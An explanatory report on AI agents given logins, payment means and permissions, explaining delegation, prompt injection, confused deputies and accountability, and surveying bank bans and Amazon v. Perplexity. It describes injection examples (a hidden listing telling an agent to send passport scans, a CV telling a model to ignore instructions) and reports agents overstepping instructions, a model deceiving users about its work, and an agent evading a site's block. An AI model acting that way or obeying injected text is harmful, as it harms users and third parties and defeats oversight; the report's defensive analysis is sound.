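# AI agents with access to identity, payments and permissions: capability and accountability

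## What an AI agent needs before it can act for someone

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal someone has set. Most current agents run on a large language model, the same kind of program that powers chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent can open a web page, query a database, send a message or make a payment, then use the result to choose its next action. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, distinguish agents from older automation such as trading bots because designers could list beforehand nearly everything a trading bot might do, but cannot do this for an agent. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The provider is the company that supplies the agent, whether or not it also trained the model.

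One such product is OpenAI's line of personal agents, called dots. The Japanese edition of the launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel among the advertised uses.

Suppose a parent asks an agent to arrange a week by the sea for four people during the school holidays, for at most $5,000. The request gives the agent a goal, but an airline will not issue tickets and a bank will not release money on that basis alone. At each step, the agent needs something that another company will accept.

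| Step | What the agent relies on | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and email | An access token that permits reading | The email and calendar company |
| Log in to travel sites | The parent's own login, or a token if the site offers one | Each travel site |
| Compare offers | No credential for public pages, only text that strangers wrote | The sites it visits |
| Pay | The parent's approval and a substitute card number | The payment service, the card network and the bank; the seller sees only the substitute |
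| Send confirmations | Permission to send from the parent's address | The email company and the recipients |

Only the provider has the original instruction, with its ceiling of $5,000.

### The calendar and the mailbox

The agent starts by reading the school dates in the parent's calendar and last year's bookings in the mailbox. Many services let the agent's provider get this access with a token issued under a standard called OAuth, which is better than asking for the parent's email password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the current version of the standard, which is meant for cases like this, where one company's software needs limited access to something a person keeps with another company.

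Usually, the provider sends the parent's browser to a login page that the email company runs. She types her password there, where the provider can't see it, and a consent screen lists the access the agent would get. If she agrees, the email company's authorisation server gives the provider a code. The provider sends the code back with proof of its own identity and receives the token. The token is a string of characters that the agent attaches to every later request, and the email company checks it before releasing anything.

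When a user connects an AI agent to her email account, her password authenticates her, meaning that it establishes who is acting. By clicking to approve on the consent screen, she delegates part of her own authority to the agent under stated conditions. The agent then holds a token, a string of data that represents this authority. Each time the email company checks the token, it makes an authorisation decision about what whoever holds it may do. The password and the token are both credentials, which are data that a system accepts as proof of identity or authority.

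The stated conditions are mainly scope and lifetime. Scope is the set of resources and operations that the delegation covers, so a token for reading the calendar does not let the agent delete an appointment. The company that issues the token also sets its lifetime, often about an hour. An agent that watches prices for three weeks needs longer, so the issuer can add a refresh token, which the provider exchanges for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. The parent has then given the agent standing access, which is authority that stays valid between tasks until it expires or she withdraws it. Some of the features used to sell agents depend on standing access. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

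To withdraw the access, the parent removes the agent in her account settings at the email company, which then refuses the refresh token. An access token already in use may still work after that. Hardt allows for two designs. In one, the token points to a record that the issuer keeps and can cancel at once. In the other, the token itself contains the permission and is digitally signed, and a server that checks only the signature will accept it until it expires.

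### The travel sites

Where a travel site offers no tokens, the agent has to log in as the parent. Since 2 December 2026, dots have been able to sign in to websites through ChatGPT's Password Manager or 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). A password manager can protect the password until login, but the site still receives the parent's own login, and the agent can then do anything she could do there herself, including cancelling a different booking or changing the contact address.

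Hardt's reasons for replacing shared passwords apply here almost unchanged. The outside software must store the password, which gives it full access to the account with no time limit. A breach at the company that stored the password exposes everything the password protects. The parent can cut off one app only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft revision of the standard, adds that people reuse passwords, so a leak at one service can open accounts at unrelated ones.

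The travel site's log will also be misleading, because it will show that the parent logged in and booked when the agent did both. Tang and Saadé observe that users and even administrators often cannot tell whether a person, an agent or both performed an action.

The parent can delegate only her own authority, and an airline decides whether software may shop on its website. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*).

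### Payment and confirmations

Many people would want an agent to get their approval before it makes a payment, even if they delegated the task to it weeks ago. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of one proposed action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, distinguishes an approval from the grant that starts a task. The grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under conditions, while an approval allows a particular sensitive operation or widens the grant.

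ChatGPT Wallet is a payment feature that OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. As Constantin describes it, users enter their card details a single time. Whenever the agent wants to buy something, they check what is in the order, what it costs and which card will pay, and approve it with their face or fingerprint. The card network then issues a payment token, which replaces the card number, unlike an OAuth token, which replaces a login. The payment token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed. Other schemes use a digitally signed record of the user's authorisation, called a mandate.

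The parent would approve the flights, then the cottage, then the hire car, but her spending limit applies to their total cost. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits they set on spending, category or time period.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a smaller example of how little each company knows. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and not to buy it, but the agent buys it. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three records can be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The retailer has no reason to refuse the order, because an access token that the user granted weeks earlier still permits checkout.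 In the holiday example, the provider never passes on the $5,000 figure, so the airline sees only a valid login and card number.

To send confirmations, which look harmless by comparison, the agent needs permission to send mail. It writes to the grandparents, the parent's employer and the owner of the cottage, who wants copies of the passports. It also relies on the recipients' trust in messages from the parent's address, which is not a permission that a server can issue. Zhou and Zhang argue that each trust boundary, meaning each place where data or control passes to another party, needs its own authorisation. Permission to read the passport scans in the mailbox therefore does not include permission to send them to a stranger. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, which would at least let a recipient see that an agent is writing.

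### Text that the agent takes as an instruction

An agent may need no credentials to compare offers, since the pages are public, but this is the step where it is most exposed, because it reads text written by strangers while it has access to the parent's mailbox, logins and means of payment. Suppose one cottage listing contains white text on a white background telling any AI agent to forward the family's passport scans to a certain address before booking. If the agent obeys, it has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone other than its user.

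David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to fix. In his example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat the sentence as a command. Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms (SQL injection). Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it could never run the data. That fix doesn't work for a language model, which receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make a model favour its instructions over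 commands in the data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely.

This argument is based on how the models work. Only experiments can show how often an attack succeeds against a particular product. David C says designers should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker could do little damage through an agent that only compares prices, but could use the parent's agent to send mail from her account.

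Security engineers met a simpler form of the problem decades ago. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

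No one had broken in, and the permission check worked as designed. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler: it had authority from both the operators and the user who ran it, but no way to mark which authority it was using for a given file. His remedy was to have the user supply a reference that both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it, instead of just a file name. The user had no right to write to the billing file and so could not have supplied such a reference.

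A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. In the holiday example, whoever wrote the cottage listing has no access to the mailbox, but the agent does. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. Hardy's compiler could have been rewritten to use separate authorities for statistics and debugging output, but a model that has read the parent's request and the listing together keeps no reliable boundary between them.

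### What accountability requires

Accountability means being able to determine who authorised an action, who could have prevented it and who must compensate for any harm it causes. A system can make it possible to determine one of these but not the others.

Attribution means finding out what acted, under what authority and for whom. A confused deputy makes this harder because the records look legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights and approves payments. Every entry in the audit log carries the agent's trusted identity, so the fraud takes longer to notice.

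An action can be prevented only if a person or mechanism can stop it before it takes effect. The parent can do this at the payment screen if she can tell from it that something is wrong. Dots also have an activity view where, Ortiz reports, users can monitor, stop or redirect background work, though this helps only if they are looking. The email company can refuse a token, but it cannot know that the passports should have stayed where they were.

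Redress means that someone has to repair the harm or pay for it. When an agent causes damage, Tang and Saadé write, the responsible party could be the developer, the platform that hosted the agent, the organisation that deployed it, the party it acted for, or anyone who manipulated it. They warn that victims may be left without recourse if nobody settles which of these is responsible. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but a cottage booked in the wrong town may not count as defective.

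An agent's actions can also harm someone other than its user. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal. Identifying the assistant responsible seems to have been easy, but that would not by itself give the other customer the place back. That customer had never agreed to deal with an agent.

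People fall into roughly four camps on what to do about this. Some would have websites, banks and employers refuse agents access wherever a mistake would be serious. Others would let an agent prepare anything, but require a person to approve each consequential step. A third group would rely on ordinary software outside the model to enforce limits, such as narrow permissions and spending caps, which should hold even when the agent has been deceived. The fourth would impose legal duties on the companies that supply agents, including a duty of loyalty to the user, so that these companies have to answer for what their agents do.

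## Why more useful agents need more access

The four camps would limit agents in different ways, but they all start by observing that an agent can do more damage as it becomes more useful. This is mostly because of what people want done and how permissions work.

### From a task to a set of permissions

Most of a task's value comes at the end, when something outside the conversation changes. An agent that gives the parent a shortlist of cottages saves her an evening, but she still has to book, pay and write to everyone. Companies advertise agents that do these steps too. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such product, and *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) adds that it can order groceries and call customer service.

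Each of these effects needs a credential that another company accepts, as the holiday example showed. The user can list the permissions beforehand for a short job, such as moving a dentist's appointment, but this is harder for a week's holiday because neither she nor the agent knows at the start which steps the task will take. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may discover a resource, or switch to another tool, only after it has seen intermediate results. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records, which it can process locally or send to a hosted service. Either method produces the report, but sending the records to the hosted service needs a separate permission.

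The journalist Casey Newton used one of OpenAI's dots, which are work-focused AI agents, to help him complete a form for an insurance broker, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The agent had to track down the lease, look things up on city websites and go through budget papers. A user who had to list the necessary files in advance might well have named the lease and forgotten the budget.

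The user can answer a request for each new permission as it comes up, or grant at the start whatever the task might plausibly need. Granting access at the start is less work, but it usually leaves the agent with more authority than it uses. Suppose the holiday agent can log in to nine travel sites and books through three of them. The other six logins don't help with the holiday, but anyone who deceives the agent can still exploit them. Software can narrow the permissions, but only as the plan takes shape.

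Permissions that are acceptable separately may also be unacceptable together. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the hypothetical example of a policy that lets an agent hold either the right to read sensitive data or the right to publish externally, but never both. A system that checks one permission at a time would approve each of them and so allow the forbidden pair. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of permissions, from 10 pairs with five permissions to 190 with twenty.

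Many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. An agent that can read the parent's mail and open web pages can therefore get into accounts she never connected to it. By letting it read her mail, she has given it something close to the power to log in as her.

Anyone can work out by reasoning that such combinations exist, but finding out how often deployed agents misuse them requires data. Zhu and Wang's paper presents a design with constructed test cases and does not address that question.

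### The arithmetic of expected loss

A simple formula shows why fewer mistakes need not mean smaller losses:

expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × average loss

All the figures below are invented.

| | Narrow agent | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 20 | 400 |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average loss from a harmful action | $30 | $150 |
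| Expected loss a month | $12 | $300 |
| Time to approve every action, at 30 seconds each | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The broad agent's error rate is a quarter as high, but it acts twenty times as often and each mistake costs five times as much on average, so its expected loss is 25 times larger. To bring that loss back to $12 with the same activity and average cost per mistake, its error rate would have to fall 25-fold, to one in 5,000.

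A sensible user might still choose the broad agent, even though its mistakes cost 75 cents per action, compared with 60 cents for the narrow one. If each action saves her $2 worth of effort, the narrow agent leaves her $28 better off each month and the broad agent $500. This is a large part of why people will keep granting access. However, the calculation assumes that the user bears the losses herself. In the gym example, it was another customer who lost a place on a waiting list.

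Rare, large mistakes are also hard to see in an average. Suppose 95 per cent of the broad agent's harmful actions cost $50 and the rest cost $2,050, keeping the average at $150. A ceiling of $100 on any single loss would reduce the average to $52.50 and the monthly figure from $300 to $105, even though the agent errs as often as before. But if the ceiling works by refusing payments over $100, the agent can no longer buy the flights. The ceiling also doesn't prevent harm that doesn't involve payments, such as sending passport scans to a stranger. And a deceived agent could lose up to $100 on each of its 400 actions, or $40,000, so the user would want a monthly ceiling as well.

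Approving every action also takes the parent's time. If she values it at $30 an hour, 400 approvals cost her $100 a month. That is worthwhile only if she prevents at least a third of the expected loss, and people who confirm hundreds of actions may not look closely at each one.

### What agents are given in practice

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "built to handle everything". Only Pro subscribers could use them at the launch on 29 September 2026. Ortiz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two reasons: dots need a lot of computing power, and a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. Nine weeks later OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan, crediting efficiency improvements, so running costs seem to have been an important constraint. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.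 Dots are also limited by rules that users can set and by a separate check before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

Meta's agent Muse has grown faster. More than 10 million people had used it by 21 October, six weeks after its launch, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). Demand was so high that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a secure and private agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Muse can use other apps to send emails and make payments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps one user's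 work separate from another's.

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. A provider paid this way earns more when its agent buys more, so it has a reason to make purchases easy to delegate. The number of Muse users is weak evidence of how much access people give it, since one person may have given it a shopping list and another a bank card.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better evidence on what agents do. The company's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its Claude models. A tool call is a single request from an agent to a piece of software. The researchers also followed whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, and used Claude to classify the records.

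Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. About 80 per cent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls, looked irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work without a stop stayed at around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by one stretch in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

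These findings fit the scaling argument, since supervision decreases as tasks get harder, but they don't establish it. Anthropic sees only its own customers. It cannot tell a real financial trade from a simulated one, and it found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The researchers also had to judge customers' tool calls one at a time, so the method is poorly suited to finding dangerous combinations of permissions. For example, if one call reads a confidential file and the next posts a summary of it, each may look harmless.

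Use has grown since then, at least among programmers. In a later study, Anthropic estimated average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user. It also found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site that hosts software code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Users have more reason to delegate long tasks when agents can finish them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that METR expects an agent to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Faisal's summary of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months,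 and recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of a working week measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks in METR's established test suite come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. A 50% success rate is also a poor basis for giving an agent access to payments.

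Statistical checks support the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

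Performance on everyday work is further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal horizons as about 16 minutes and nine minutes. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

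The doubling is therefore a good reason to expect people to delegate longer jobs, but the results on everyday work suggest that many of those jobs will go wrong somewhere.

### Whether better models need less access

A more capable agent could also be safer. It should make fewer mistakes, be harder to deceive, and find ways to do a task with fewer permissions. When preparing the report, for instance, it might process the records locally and never ask to send them anywhere. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that fit permissions to the plan an agent proposes, and a better planner could make better use of them. If these effects are large enough, the more capable agent would lose less than the narrow one. With 400 actions a month, one harmful action in 10,000 and an average loss of $100 per harmful action, it would lose an average of $4 a month, a third of what the narrow agent loses.

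Some of the data support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the same figures show people supervising the agent less as it improves, as the scaling argument predicts. The figures also come from programming, where tests catch many errors before they have effects outside the company.

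Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, access does not automatically grow at the same rate as capability, and users and providers can limit it.

Other evidence suggests that new models won't always be more trustworthy than the ones before them. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. OpenAI's testing caught the problem in this case.

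Models are also weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. However, Faisal notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Whether a cottage is the kind of place the parent had in mind is likewise a matter of judgement. Mistakes about what a user wanted may therefore decline more slowly than coding errors, although this is an extrapolation because METR did not test purchases.

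These studies show that agents succeed more often and that people delegate more to them, but not which effect is larger. None of the studies measured money lost or harm done, and usage data cannot show how well a model resists a determined attacker. None reports a fall in errors close to the 25-fold drop that the hypothetical broad agent would need to lose as little as the narrow one.

### From single delegations to large-scale harm

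The losses discussed so far each affect one user. If agents fail independently, a provider or an insurer can plan for the total losses across users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people each have an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of losing $500 in a given month. About 1,000 of them will lose money each month, rarely fewer than 900 or more than 1,100, and the total will be around $500,000.

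Now suppose that all million agents run on the same model, and that each month there is a one in 1,000 chance that a flaw in the model makes them all fail at once. The expected loss is still $500,000 a month. But in almost every month users lose nothing, and in the month when the agents fail they lose $500 million in total, so they could see years of good results and have little warning of the failure.

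Dots launched on a single model, and Meta's agent alone has more than 10 million users. A web page that deceives one agent could plausibly deceive many others on the same model, though differences in what each agent has read and is allowed to do would protect some of them. A simultaneous failure across millions of users' agents is still a conjecture. Sharing a model also lets the provider fix every agent with one update, if it notices the flaw in time.

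Users also never grant the total authority that a provider's agents hold. If 10 million people each let an agent spend $500 a month, the provider's systems can direct up to $5 billion a month, although each user agreed only to her own $500.

Purchases are a second way agents could cause large-scale harm. Zhu and Wang note that a successful purchase or sign-up may leave an agent with more authority than it started with, by giving it a new credential, an account, a rented computer or even another agent. In one of their constructed cases, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and can affect outside networks. In another, an agent uses four aliases to enrol four free workers where the rules allow only one, and a spending limit never applies because the workers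 are free. In a third, the seller refunds the purchase but the credential keeps working.

An agent could end up outside anyone's control without seeking power. Suppose the parent asks for cheap flights "whenever they come up", and the agent rents a server to keep checking. She later stops using the service, but the server keeps running and still holds a login she has forgotten. The problem is more serious if the agent also has its own income and uses it to rent more machines and start more agents. If one of these agents harms somebody, the victim may be unable to find anyone who knows it exists or can stop it.

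| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Users give agents logins, means of payment and standing access | Observed in dots and Muse |
| Many users' agents run on one model | Observed in dots |
| One flaw makes most of those agents fail together | Conjectured |
| A permitted purchase brings authority that nobody intended | Shown in Zhu and Wang's constructed cases |
| An agent obtains computing power and sets up further agents on it | Evaluators test parts of this; conjectured for consumer agents |
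| The agents pay their own way and have no reachable owner | Conjectured |

Ordinary billing would often interrupt this sequence. A server that the agent rented on the parent's card stops when she cancels the card or it expires, and the payment record identifies her. ChatGPT Wallet also asks for her approval before each purchase. To avoid these interruptions, the agents would have to hold or earn money that no bank ties to a person, most likely cryptocurrency. Anthropic found a group of tool calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit with little apparent human direction, but could not determine whether any of the trades were real.

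## The case for keeping agents out

People who favour keeping agents out argue that nobody has yet agreed to take responsibility when agents fail, and they can hold this view even if they think agents usually work. A bank that lets no agent into its customers' accounts never has to work out who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong place. They also argue that a company can always admit agents later, but may never recover money that an agent has already moved.

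### Banks

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. He said letting in any agent that came along was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). Citi has a similar ban, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks unauthorised agents. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, explained that "we want to have control over authentication and the experience", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

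Albu reports that Bank of America will keep its limits until it has protocols for deciding who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI authorised. The bank also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved.

Banks also struggle to identify who is acting when an agent logs in with a customer's password. Executives told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. One said the bank struggled to distinguish an agent with the customer's permission from one that had broken in. A fraud team therefore cannot block every agent without locking out willing customers, or allow every agent without letting thieves through. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a transaction does not count as unauthorised if the customer shared the login,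 which could leave the customer with the loss.

There is little public evidence of harm. Mills relies on unnamed sources, who describe agents contacting call centres and apparently acting independently of their users' instructions, but gives no figure for money lost. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it had not observed any rogue ones on its platforms. Wurster gets a daily count of the agents Schwab has blocked and says "it's not many". Hong mentions a more alarming case, in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. But criminals ran those agents, so a ban on customers' own agents would have done little to stop them. The banks are mostly acting on the possibility of harm. That is defensible when the feared loss is rare and large, but nobody can yet say how much loss the bans prevent.

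Rather than ban agents completely, most banks allow, or are moving towards allowing, read-only access, which lets software see balances but not move money. JPMorgan supports this through open banking providers, companies that pass on account data with the customer's consent. Hong writes that Scalable Capital, a German bank, has let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok since August 2026, but they must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

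### Researchers who oppose full autonomy

The banks object to agents that other companies supply. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building fully autonomous agents, whoever supplies them. They rank systems by how much the model controls what the program does next. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on this. At successive levels above that, the model picks between branches that a programmer wrote, chooses which tools to call, and decides whether to continue for another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code, so its designers can no longer list everything it might do.

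The researchers argue that the risk to people rises with each level of autonomy because people give up more control. They foresee harms from full autonomy and find no clear benefit to outweigh them. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

That is a strong argument for having a person check any action that could be catastrophic, but a weaker one against an agent that books cottages. Taken literally, the proposal is also out of date, because programming agents now routinely write and run code. Later papers propose different limits. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses "fully autonomous" only for AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight, which would rule out far fewer products.

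*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A designer could therefore build a very capable agent whose user still approves what it does. Users may not keep to that role, however, since Anthropic's usage data showed less human involvement on harder tasks.

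### Refusing combinations of powers

Security engineers have developed a partial version of exclusion that withholds certain combinations of powers from unattended agents. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A prompt injection can make an agent with all three leak the data. Even an agent without email can leak data if it can load an image from a web address, because it can put the data in the address.

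Some companies sell filters that are supposed to catch such attacks. Willison notes that a product advertised as stopping 95 per cent of them would get a failing grade in web security, where attackers keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from data theft to other damage. It recommends that, within one session, an agent have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the rule requires human supervision or another reliable check. An agent that reads email from strangers and can delete the user's files, but cannot send anything out, does not meet all the conditions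 of Willison's trifecta because it cannot leak the files. It still breaks Meta's rule, since an attacker could make it delete them.

Applied to the family holiday, the combinations work out like this:

| What the agent has | What it can do for the parent | What a malicious listing could make it do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and untrusted content | Read her mailbox and the listings, then suggest a cottage for her to book | Recommend the wrong cottage |
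| Untrusted content and the power to act | Browse and send enquiries from an empty account | Send junk enquiries or reserve a fake cottage |
| Private data and the power to act | Send the passport scans to an owner she has named | Nothing, because it never reads the listing |
| All three | Arrange the whole holiday | Send the passport scans to a stranger |

Even the agent in the top row needs limits on which web addresses it may open, or it could leak her data while browsing. The second row shows why having only two of the properties is not always safe. Willison pointed out that an agent exposed to untrusted content and able to act can do harm without private data. Meta changed the label for the pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

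The rule is also hard to follow. Anyone can send the parent an email, so an agent that reads her new mail is reading untrusted content. An always-on agent that keeps notes may carry an attacker's text from one session into a later one where it has more power. And a user who wants to delegate a whole task usually wants an agent with all three properties. Meta's own agent, Muse, can see bank balances if the user connects her accounts, and can send emails and make payments. Under Meta's rule, it would need supervision or another reliable check in any session where it used those powers after reading a stranger's web page.

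### Amazon v. Perplexity

Banks have mostly enforced their bans themselves, but Amazon asked a court to help it keep out Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user.

The dispute began before Comet existed, according to a letter from Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed, which risked making returns difficult, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts while presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block.

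The letter also gives reasons a shop might want to exclude agents. Kaba writes that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it did not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Security researchers had reported that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing, and disguising the agent made those risks harder for Amazon to manage. Amazon demanded that Perplexity identify the agent and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. In a public statement, Amazon compared this to food delivery apps, which let restaurants decide whether to take part.

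Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under a Californian law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Amazon argued in its complaint that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

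On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity, while the case continues, from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems. She also ordered it to destroy the data it had collected there. Search Engine Journal reported that she found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. On this reading, an agent needs permission from both the user and the site.

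The appeal depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, adds that the user's password stays on her device. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

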